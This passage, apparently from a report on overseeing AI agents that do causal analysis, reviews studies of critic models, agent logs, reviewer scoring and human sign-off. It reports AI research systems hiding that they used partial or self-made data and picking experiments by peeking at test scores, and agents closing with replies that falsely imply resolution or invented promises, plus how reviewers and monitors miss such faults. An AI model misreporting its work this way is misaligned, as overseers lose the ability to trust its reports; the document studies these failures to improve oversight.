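The failed placebo test is the best evidence that at least some of the gap was bias, because a change in population wouldn't explain an effect on something that Type X couldn't have affected. Chou and colleagues don't report whether the placebo test passed after trimming. They do show that the estimate is stable once they drop members with propensity scores below 0.005 or above 0.995, so the exact cutoff matters little.

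An evaluator could learn more by rerunning the original regression on only the members who remained after trimming. If the new estimate nearly matched the workflow's, the choice of members would explain most of the gap. If it were still four times as large, the difference would have to come from the method. Neither result would reveal the true effect, so the 25% figure shows that the audit changed the answer, but not how much closer the answer came to the truth.

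### Do the critic's grades predict accuracy?

Netflix had the critic grade the workflow's estimates on the 231 datasets from the 2016 competition. The critic rated 192 satisfactory and 39 unsatisfactory. The satisfactory estimates had a significantly lower RMSE, and their confidence intervals had better coverage. A user who discarded the unsatisfactory estimates would have avoided many of the worst errors.

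This result is useful because an agent that can tell when its estimate is unreliable is safer than one that is right just as often but can't tell. How useful it is depends on which problems those 39 datasets had.

Because Dorie and colleagues built the competition data without hidden confounders, the critic had no opportunity to detect one or to miss one.

In some settings, overlap is poor because the organisers chose people with extreme values on several variables and set their probability of treatment to zero. They made sure that everyone who was treated had untreated counterparts, which was enough for the effect that entrants had to estimate. But the ATE also covers the people who could never have been treated, and the data contain no similar people who were treated to compare them with. Chou and colleagues graded estimates of the ATE so that a meaningful number of diagnostics would fail.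 The test therefore shows that the critic can recognise visible problems such as poor overlap, but not that it can recognise the failure that matters most on real data.

It also doesn't separate the critic's effect from that of the diagnostics. The critic was given the diagnostics when it graded each estimate, so a simple rule that rejected any analysis with poor overlap might have done as well. Comparing the critic with such a rule would show what the language model adds.

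The job-training data gave a similar result. The critic refused to certify the agent's estimate in 19 of the 20 tests with the PSID men, citing very poor overlap. This was sensible, since the agent's median error on those data was 52%. But the paper doesn't report how often the critic certified estimates for the CPS men, on which the agent did much better, so we can't tell whether the critic was distinguishing good estimates from bad ones or was just strict. We also can't tell whether it noticed any hidden confounding. Dorie and colleagues point out that when a method misses an experimental result on data like these, nobody can tell whether an unrecorded variable or a badly fitting model caused the error.

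An evaluator could test for hidden confounding by taking simulated data, deleting the column for an important confounder, and having the critic grade the analysis again. The grade should get worse, but it could improve if the critic checks only balance and overlap. Suppose that 95% of enthusiasts play the game and only 5% of the others do, that the two types are equally common, and that the game has no effect. With enthusiasm recorded, every member's propensity score is outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9, so the analysis fails the overlap check. If the evaluator deletes the column, everyone appears to have a 50% chance of playing. Overlap then looks perfect, and the balance check detects no differences. But 94% of players stay, compared with 76% of non-players, so the agent reports an effect of 18 percentage points when the true effect is zero.

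The newsletter would reveal the problem, since 58% of players but only 22% of non-players would have opened it before the game existed. A test of the critic should therefore include some placebo outcomes that share the deleted confounder and some that don't, to see whether the critic asks for a placebo test and takes a failure seriously.

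## Can models find errors in an agent's record?

The critic in oci-agent reads one notebook with a fixed set of diagnostics. An agent that writes its own code can leave a much longer and messier record of commands, outputs and messages, which most people wouldn't want to read. A company could use another model to search that record for mistakes. This works only if the record contains enough to reveal them, and the company also needs to know how often the reviewing model is right.

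### What the record has to contain

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that an agent's record has to meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. They wrote with agents that send emails and issue payments in mind, but each condition has a counterpart in a causal analysis:

| Condition | Auditor's question | What a causal analysis has to keep |
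|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | The code, data and settings behind each estimate |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Failed runs and rejected specifications |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | The facts each rule depends on, such as when the company measured each column |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Whether the principal, the actor or the critic removed a control variable |
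| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

Rejected specifications are important to record but easy to leave out. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and an agent tries 20 specifications and reports one that is significant at the 5% level. If the 20 tests were independent, at least one would be significant 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Specifications that share data are correlated, so the real figure is usually lower. Someone who reads only the final code sees one ordinary regression and can't tell that the agent tried 19 others.

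Even a log with just one specification is ambiguous, because the agent may have tried others without logging them. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest that agents may need to mark the start and end of each phase of their work.

The third condition can fail even when the log is very long. For example, if the log contains a column called "watch hours" but no dates, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rule "adjust only for variables measured before the game came out". Nian and colleagues prove more generally that a rule is undecidable if it depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, however many entries there are.

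For the fifth condition, they rank records from those that anyone can edit unnoticed to those with digital signatures. Records that use a code to link each entry to the previous one, so that changing an entry breaks the chain, rank in between. Checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in their tests, so speed is not much of an obstacle.

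### Scoring a reviewer

To test a reviewer, an evaluator gives it some records with known errors, often ones she planted, and some sound records. The hit rate H is the share of flawed records that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound records that it flags. H means little without F, because a reviewer that flags every record has a hit rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, combines the two rates into two separate measures:

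sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(97.7%) is about 2. Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer tells flawed work from sound work. The criterion measures how much it takes to make the reviewer object, and a negative value means that the reviewer objects readily.

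| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the records are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 84% | 16% | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0 | 84% |
| Reviewer B | 97.7% | 50% | 2 − 0 = 2 | −1 | 74% |

Reviewer B is just as good at telling flawed work from sound work, and its accuracy is lower only because it has a lower threshold for objecting. The company might fix that by changing B's instructions, whereas a reviewer with a low d′ needs more information or a better model. B could be the better choice if a missed error does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a false alarm.

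### The paper alone, or the paper with logs and code

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined how much a full record helps in finding errors. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that design machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. In some runs, the systems used only part of the supplied data or generated their own, and didn't always disclose this in their papers. A reader would be equally uninformed if an agent dropped rows from a company's file without saying so.

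The systems also let test results influence which experiment they reported. Researchers are supposed to keep test data for one final check, because the best of many test scores will overstate how well the method works. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of trials, but had never chosen it before the reversal. An analyst who runs many specifications and reports the one with the largest effect makes a similar mistake.

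They then tested whether a model could detect four faults: poorly chosen benchmarks, test data leaking into training, misleading metrics and selective reporting. For each fault they collected 200 projects, half of them with the fault, and planted it by hand where it was rare. The reviewer was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last row below follows from the overall hit and false-alarm rates:

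| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| False alarms | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| Accuracy | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| d′ | 0.07 | 1.31 |

The reviewer performed close to chance when it saw only the paper. For selective reporting, the fault most similar to searching through specifications, adding the logs and code raised the detection rate from 32% to 67%, with almost no change in false alarms.

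The better result is still too weak for unsupervised review. If 100 of 1,000 analyses had a fault, this reviewer would flag about 78 of them along with 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only 22% of its flags would be correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old and fairly small model, and a current one would probably make better use of the logs, but any model given only the paper would still lack the facts that the paper leaves out.

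### When a high hit rate isn't detection

A reviewer can seem to find errors that it cannot see. Mohammadi (2026) demonstrated this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk. He copied correct runs by a scripted agent and planted one fault in each copy, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones.

Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply to the customer unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. It flagged the clean original runs just as often, because its input was the same for each faulty run and its original. The model was reacting to the situation, such as a full-price refund, and not to the fault.

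When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Both the extra information and the instruction mattered. In a later comparison, the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, and its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher on these faults than on their clean originals. The difference was 100 points when it was told to check each step.

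But the step-by-step reviewer rarely checked the reply itself. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies. In one, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The reviewer caught one promise all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts.

Both results matter for a causal analysis. A reviewer that sees only the report may be unable to tell whether the agent tried one specification or twenty. Even a reviewer that works carefully through the notebook may accept a conclusion that the estimates don't support. In the immigration study, Claude Code's conclusions changed far more than its estimates did under a slanted prompt, which is a good reason to check the conclusion separately.

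A reviewer's score on planted errors may also overstate how well it finds real ones. Mohammadi let a model run the support desk for 60 episodes, and a rule-based program found 13 failures, all early stops. The step-by-step reviewer flagged only 6 of them, although it had caught 44 of the 50 early stops that he planted. In the seven it missed, the agent had ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution. These are small numbers from one small model.

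### Elaborate explanations and false alarms

Agents often give an account of their work along with the result, and a confident account might lead a reviewer to approve a bad analysis. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy*, using five models as overseers on 19 tasks. In each task, an assistant recommends a restaurant that is supposed to meet several requirements, such as low prices, good food and good service. The recommendation either meets them all or fails exactly one, and the overseer has customer reviews that include the evidence against the bad choice.

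The recommendation and the reviews stayed the same while the assistant's account of its work changed. At one extreme there was no account. At the other, the assistant described its checks at length and claimed to have re-examined the very requirement that the bad recommendation broke. The experiment produced 4,551 usable judgments. When the reviews had no labels to show which restaurant they described, the five models together scored:

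| Account of the work | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the extra claim | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers caught nearly every error, but longer accounts led them to reject more correct work. Chen and colleagues conclude that longer accounts lowered the overseers' threshold for rejecting work (the criterion) without reducing their ability to tell errors from correct work (sensitivity).

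The rise in false alarms is clear, but the evidence on sensitivity is weaker than the d′ column suggests. A hit rate of 100% would make d′ infinite, so researchers apply a small correction that depends on the number of judgments. With ten times as many judgments and still no misses, d′ in the last two rows would have been about 3.3. The errors were too easy to find for the study to show whether an elaborate account makes harder errors less visible. Chen and colleagues say they didn't test concealed errors.

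False alarms also varied widely by model, rising from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B but only from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen's stated confidence did not help identify its mistakes, since it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when Qwen wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

In about 60% of the false alarms, the overseer's stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews eliminated that reason and cut Qwen's false-alarm rate with the longest account from 96% to 65%. An agent's record can have the same weakness if it holds 20 balance tables without showing which specification each belongs to. Labelling the tables takes little work.

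The other common problem remained even with labels. Some overseers rejected a recommendation because no review confirmed that it met one of the requirements. In causal inference, a reviewer that treated unconfirmed requirements as unmet would reject every observational estimate, because no record can confirm unconfoundedness.

### Finding the decision that matters in a long record

Chen and colleagues' overseers had a short list of reviews to read, but an agent's working record may run to tens of thousands of words, with the important decision in one line of code. That line might drop every member with missing viewing hours, which would remove most of the newest members from the analysis.

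In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on records from software engineering. One part used records of 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The model had to name the decision that most needed the user's confirmation and cite one or two pieces of evidence. The models cited at least one correct piece in 34% to 55% of sessions.

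Session length seems to be part of the difficulty. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of the sessions to 42% in the longest third. Sun and colleagues compared different sessions rather than lengthening the same ones, so the longest sessions may also have been harder in other ways.

They also wrote a program that reorganises a record before the model reads it. It puts each request together with the actions and responses that followed, groups these by task, and keeps links to the original entries. When given the reorganised record, seven of the eight models cited correct evidence in 57% to 61% of sessions, and the weakest did so in 37%.

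All of those sessions contained a decision worth raising. In a separate test, three models had to say whether there was one at all, in 50 sessions where there was and 50 where there wasn't. The values of d′ follow from the published rates:

| Model | Original record: hits | False alarms | d′ | Reorganised record: hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 0.1 | 94% | 84% | 0.6 |
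| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 0.3 | 58% | 30% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 0.3 | 54% | 16% | 1.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna has by far the most hits, but with the original record it flagged nearly every session, whether or not it contained an error. With only 50 sessions of each kind, differences of a few points could be due to chance. GLM-5.3's drop in false alarms from 36% to 16% is less likely to be due to chance.

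The answer key for these sessions consists of the decisions that users objected to. Users can object only to problems they notice, so the test leaves out bad decisions that nobody noticed, which may be the most damaging ones in a causal analysis.

### Errors that leave no trace

In all four experiments, a careful reader with the full record could confirm the errors. For example, the refund went out without an eligibility check, or the restaurant was too expensive. Some errors in causal analysis can be confirmed the same way, such as adjusting for viewing in the month after the game came out, or reporting only one of twenty specifications. The results give some reason to expect that a good model with complete, well-organised logs would catch many such errors.

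When the error is an omitted confounder, however, the agent's record could be identical in worlds A and B, no matter how detailed the logs are. A reviewer that reads only this record would then flag the estimate equally often in both worlds, so its hit rate would equal its false-alarm rate and its d′ would be zero, as it was for Mohammadi's model when it saw only the reply.

The reviewer can still use outside knowledge to ask whether something like enthusiasm affects both playing and staying. It should also ask this in world A, where the answer is no. The objection therefore gives the principal a question to investigate but doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

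An evaluator could test whether a reviewer asks such questions when it should by reusing the deleted-column test suggested for oci-agent's critic and deleting the column before the agent starts. A good reviewer would ask about enthusiasm only when the column is missing. A reviewer that warned of "possible unmeasured confounding" with or without the column would have a d′ of zero, even though its warning was correct when the column was missing.

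## Can people catch what the agent got wrong?

The main thing a person can add to an agent's analysis is knowledge of why some people got the treatment. A reviewing model can flag that something like enthusiasm might affect both playing a game and staying subscribed, and a person who works at the company may know whether it does. She might remember that the marketing team promoted the game only to members who had just finished a particular series, a detail missing from the data file.

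A person can also be held accountable. If Netflix cancels a good programme because of a bad estimate, the principal has to answer for the mistake. This is a reason to have a person sign off on the estimate even if she is no better than the agent at finding errors. Since her signature may be there only for accountability, it is not by itself evidence that the estimate is right.

### Three jobs for a reviewer

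Human oversight covers at least three jobs, and each takes different knowledge.

One job for people is framing the question. In a Netflix case, the average effect of a treatment on retention was positive, but the principal suspected that the average hid differences between members. The principal had oci-agent estimate the effect of different amounts of the treatment in four groups of members. One group benefited most, and another gained almost nothing from larger amounts. Because such requests are common, Netflix's tools now show a similar breakdown by default, which automates part of this job.

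Reviewers also have to judge the assumptions behind the analysis. *Facilitating the Adoption of Causal Inference Methods Through LLM-Empowered Co-Pilot* (Berrevoets, Piskorz and colleagues, 2025) points out that this takes both statistical and subject-matter expertise, which makes it expensive. Besides unconfoundedness, the analyst usually assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome, and that the treatment means the same thing for everyone. Both assumptions could fail for a multiplayer game. A member may stay subscribed because her friends play, and "played" could mean two minutes or fifty hours. Someone who knows the game would probably see both problems quickly, even if the file doesn't record friends or playing time.

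Berrevoets and colleagues built a system, CATE-B, that could help an expert decide which assumptions to check first. It draws a causal graph of the recorded variables, and a language model uses published research to estimate which way the uncertain arrows point, with a confidence level for each. For each possible set of control variables, CATE-B finds the arrows that would make the set invalid if they pointed the other way. It then chooses the set whose least certain arrow of this kind has the highest confidence. If that arrow has 60% confidence for one set and 90% for another, CATE-B chooses the second. An expert could then check that arrow first. She would still have to think of variables missing from the dataset, such as enthusiasm, herself, because the graph doesn't include them.

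The remaining job is checking the execution, which a good statistician can often do without knowing the business. Suppose an online shop has 100 frequent customers with ten orders each and 100 occasional customers with one order each. A coupon raises the chance of another purchase by 2 percentage points for frequent customers and 10 points for occasional ones, so the average effect per customer is 6 points. If the agent combines the customer table with the order table, it gets one row per order, and frequent customers fill 1,000 of the 1,100 rows. Averaging over these rows gives (1,000 × 2 + 100 × 10) / 1,100, or about 2.7 points. That number looks plausible, but a reviewer who checks what each row represents will find the mistake.

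### When does a reviewer improve the answer?

*Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people and AI can complement each other. Between-task complementarity means that they are good at different tasks, so an organisation can divide the work between them. Within-task complementarity means that a person follows AI advice more readily when it is correct than when it is wrong, which is what a reviewer of an agent's analysis needs to do.

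They set out the algebra in an online appendix, *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*. Rearranging one of their formulas gives the change in accuracy when a person makes the final decision with the AI's advice, compared with using the AI alone:

change = (1 − p) × q × (1 − w) − p × (1 − q) × (1 − c)

Here p is the AI's accuracy and q is the person's accuracy when she works alone. c is the chance that she accepts correct advice when she would have been wrong alone, and w is the chance that she accepts wrong advice when she would have been right alone. The first term covers cases in which she correctly overrules the AI, and the second covers cases in which she wrongly overrules it.

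Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and she accepts correct advice 80% of the time. If she accepts wrong advice 40% of the time, accuracy changes by 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036, rising from the AI's 80% to 83.6%. If she also accepts wrong advice 80% of the time, accuracy falls to 78%, and the company would do better using the AI alone.

Fügener and colleagues tested their ideas on data from a 2019 experiment in which online workers sorted 100 images into ten categories, such as breeds of dog. The AI classified 77 of the images correctly. Compared with having one person classify each image alone, using only the AI raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, and giving a person the AI's advice on every image raised it by 11.7. The benefit of adding a person depended on how well people used the advice:

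| Gain over one person working alone | AI alone | Person with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| People good at telling correct advice from wrong | 8.3 points | 14.3 points |
| People poor at telling correct advice from wrong | 9.5 points | 9.3 points |

Dividing up the images worked even better, with a gain of 19.5 points. When there were as many people as images, the best division left the 64 easiest images to the AI. One person with AI advice classified each of another 16, and several people classified each of the 20 hardest without the AI.

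This division relied on the AI's certainty to tell easy images from hard ones. A company can't sort causal analyses the same way, because an agent would be equally certain about the ten-point estimate in worlds A and B. Telling people how certain the AI was made them follow wrong advice less often, but they also followed correct advice slightly less often, and their accuracy barely changed. A confidence grade on an agent's report might likewise make reviewers more cautious without making them better at finding errors, although classifying dogs is very different from judging a causal analysis.

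### Twelve analysts and an online shop

*ORCA* (Chung, Lee and Lim, 2026) studied people doing a whole causal analysis with AI help. The 12 participants were seven undergraduates, four master's students and one early-career practitioner. Most were comfortable with Python, database queries and AI coding tools, and they knew the main causal concepts. Few had used methods such as instrumental variables.

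The participants worked on a simulated database for an online shop, with 18 tables, 130 variables and known causal effects. Each person did two tasks, with up to an hour for each. Both tasks required assembling a dataset from the tables, drawing a causal graph and estimating an average treatment effect.

Each participant did one task with an ordinary assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which could inspect the database and run queries and Python code. They did the other task with ORCA, which uses separate agents for the data, the graph and the estimate. ORCA also keeps a shared record of the user's decisions and stops at checkpoints so the user can approve or revise each step. Chung and colleagues varied which system participants used first.

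With the ordinary assistant, participants spent 77% of their time exploring the data. They reworked their datasets so often that they found it hard to tell whether their earlier results were still valid, and many went on without explicitly checking them. Only 8.3% of the final estimates, or one in twelve, fell within the confidence interval of the true effect. The published rates correspond to these numbers of people:

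| | Ordinary assistant | ORCA |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset included the treatment and the outcome | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Graph included the treatment and the outcome | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Produced an estimate | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Estimate fell within the true effect's interval | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

Eight of the nine people who finished with the ordinary assistant therefore had an estimate outside the interval. In their abstract, Chung and colleagues credit ORCA with raising the rate of successful end-to-end analyses by 42 percentage points, which matches the bottom row of the table. The share of people who produced any estimate rose by only 8 points, or one person.

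ORCA reduced time spent on data exploration by about 76% and total time by 21%. Participants seemed to spend longer on the graph and the estimate, but those increases were not statistically significant.

The gain in accuracy is promising but uncertain. Even if all five additional successes came from people who had failed with the ordinary assistant, and nobody did worse with ORCA, a simple paired test would give a p-value of 0.06. Chung and colleagues report that the average error was also lower with ORCA, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.32) until they excluded extreme errors by three participants who had set up the wrong dataset (p = 0.02). Those three may be the most important participants for a study of oversight, because they submitted their estimates even though their errors were far larger than anyone else's.

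The study also can't show that people caught more mistakes at ORCA's checkpoints. ORCA recommended tables, wrote queries and chose statistical methods, so it may have made fewer mistakes for people to catch. Participants asked for fewer revisions with ORCA, an average of 1.1 instead of 2.0 when drawing the graph and 0.7 instead of 1.6 when estimating the effect. That could mean there was less to correct or that people objected less often. Giving a third group ORCA without the checkpoints would help separate these explanations.

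The ordinary assistant, GPT-4o-mini, was also weak. In a separate test on the shop's database, it wrote correct queries only 7% of the time, compared with 60% for ORCA. When Chung and colleagues used GPT-5 for both, the figures were 47% without ORCA and 50% with it. The 77% therefore partly reflects how much trouble people had getting usable data with GPT-4o-mini. A current model might save an analyst time on queries, but we don't know whether she would use that time to question the assumptions.

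Participants rated their trust in ORCA at 5.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.3 for the ordinary assistant. One of the two trust questions asked whether they would use the result for a real decision. Yet only half of the people using ORCA got an estimate within the true effect's interval. Chung and colleagues don't report whether people with bad estimates trusted their results less than people with good estimates did. That comparison would be better evidence about oversight than the average rating, because a reviewer has to know which results to distrust.

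### What companies report

Netflix's 100 or more analyses a month suggest that people there find the workflow useful, but they aren't evidence that its estimates are accurate. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a product's availability shows that somebody deployed it, not that it is reliable. They also warn that giving a person a button to take over doesn't prove she has effective control. Chou and colleagues don't report how often principals reject or correct an analysis, or how often an approved one later proves wrong.

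*How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a much larger deployment. Claude answers 95% of the company's business analytics queries with about 95% accuracy, and a person must sign off on anything that goes to leadership. Those figures don't measure how well Claude does causal analysis. A typical query might ask how many users were active last week, which has one right answer once the company has defined "active". Anthropic's data scientists use the time this saves for work such as causal modelling.

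Even for these simpler questions, Anthropic has no robust way to catch a plausible wrong answer that nobody questions. *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) explains why wrong answers are likely to go unquestioned when employees get them in a chat window. A dashboard shows trends and related figures that can make a wrong number look odd, but someone who receives only one or two numbers has little to compare them with. If she doesn't look at those data regularly, she is likely to accept a confidently worded wrong answer.

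Anthropic records how often people correct Claude or give an answer a thumbs-down, and uses these rates as a rough measure of accuracy. It doesn't publish them, and they would be hard to interpret anyway, because they depend on how many errors people notice:

correction rate = error rate × share of errors that people notice

Assuming people never "correct" a right answer, a correction rate of 2% could mean that 2% of answers are wrong and people notice every error, or that 20% are wrong and people notice a tenth of them. The rate would also fall if people stopped checking. If Netflix published how often principals overrule oci-agent, that figure would have the same problem.

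### How many flawed analyses get through?

Suppose that 17% of an agent's analyses are flawed, and that a reviewer catches 70% of the flawed ones but also rejects 10% of the sound ones. The 17% is the share of estimates that oci-agent's critic graded unsatisfactory in the simulated competition data (39 of 231). It is only a convenient starting point, since nobody knows the share for real analyses. Out of 1,000 analyses:

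| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 51 | 119 | 170 |
| Sound | 747 | 83 | 830 |
| Total | 798 | 202 | 1,000 |

The reviewer approves 798 analyses, of which 51, or about 6%, are flawed. The approved analyses are much more reliable than the original 1,000, but she also rejects 83 sound ones. A company that ran 100 analyses a month would still approve about five flawed ones.

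The result depends heavily on the catch rate. With the other assumptions unchanged:

| Share of flawed analyses that the reviewer catches | Share of approved analyses that are flawed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 70% | 6% |
| 40% | 12% |
| 10% | 17% |

In the bottom row, the reviewer rejects flawed and sound analyses equally often, so her approval carries no information.

A single catch rate also hides differences between kinds of error. Suppose that 12 of every 17 flawed analyses have an error in the execution, such as counting orders instead of customers, and the other five leave out an important confounder. If the reviewer catches 90% of the execution errors but only 22% of the missing confounders, her overall catch rate is still 70%. Missing confounders, which no check of the code would find, then account for about three quarters of the flawed analyses she approves, compared with less than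 a third before the review.

### Testing the person who signs off

An evaluator can measure a reviewer's catch rate, the share of flawed analyses the reviewer rejects, only if she knows which analyses are flawed. On real observational data she usually doesn't, so she can count how many analyses the reviewer rejects but not how many flawed ones the reviewer approves.

An evaluator could plant errors in sound analyses and mix them into the reviewer's normal work, as researchers have done when testing models as reviewers. To measure a catch rate of about 70% to within 10 percentage points, she would need about 80 flawed analyses, plus a similar number of sound ones to measure false alarms. If each review took an hour, the test would take one person about a month of working time. She would also have to hide which cases were tests, because people may check more carefully when they know they are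 being tested.

The kinds of errors planted matter as much as their number. If the evaluator in the example planted only execution errors, she would measure a catch rate of 90% and conclude that about 2% of approved analyses were flawed, when the true figure was 6%.

Another method has two people review the same analyses separately, so no errors need to be planted. Suppose one finds 12 flawed analyses, the other finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The first reviewer caught eight of the second reviewer's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 80% and a total of 12 / 0.8 = 15 flawed analyses. Together they found 14, so only one seems to be missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. But the calculation assumes that the reviewers catch errors independently. If neither thinks to check whether an analysis accounts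 for enthusiasm, every analysis with that flaw will be missing from both lists and from the estimated total.

Neither method fully tests what a person is supposed to contribute. Planting a confounder in simulated data can test whether a reviewer looks for missing variables, but her knowledge of real Netflix members may not apply to simulated ones. A better approach would use the paired tests that a company can build from its old experiments. Reviewers who don't know the experimental results would approve or reject each observational analysis, and the evaluator would check whether the approved analyses came closer to those results than the rejected ones. The evaluator could also tell half of the reviewers that a manager hopes for a positive effect, since people may be as open to pressure as the agents with slanted prompts were.

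Such a test would count every kind of error, including confounders nobody had thought of. But a principal who is good at judging analyses of adverts or page designs, which a company can randomize, may be worse at judging analyses of why people choose to play a game.
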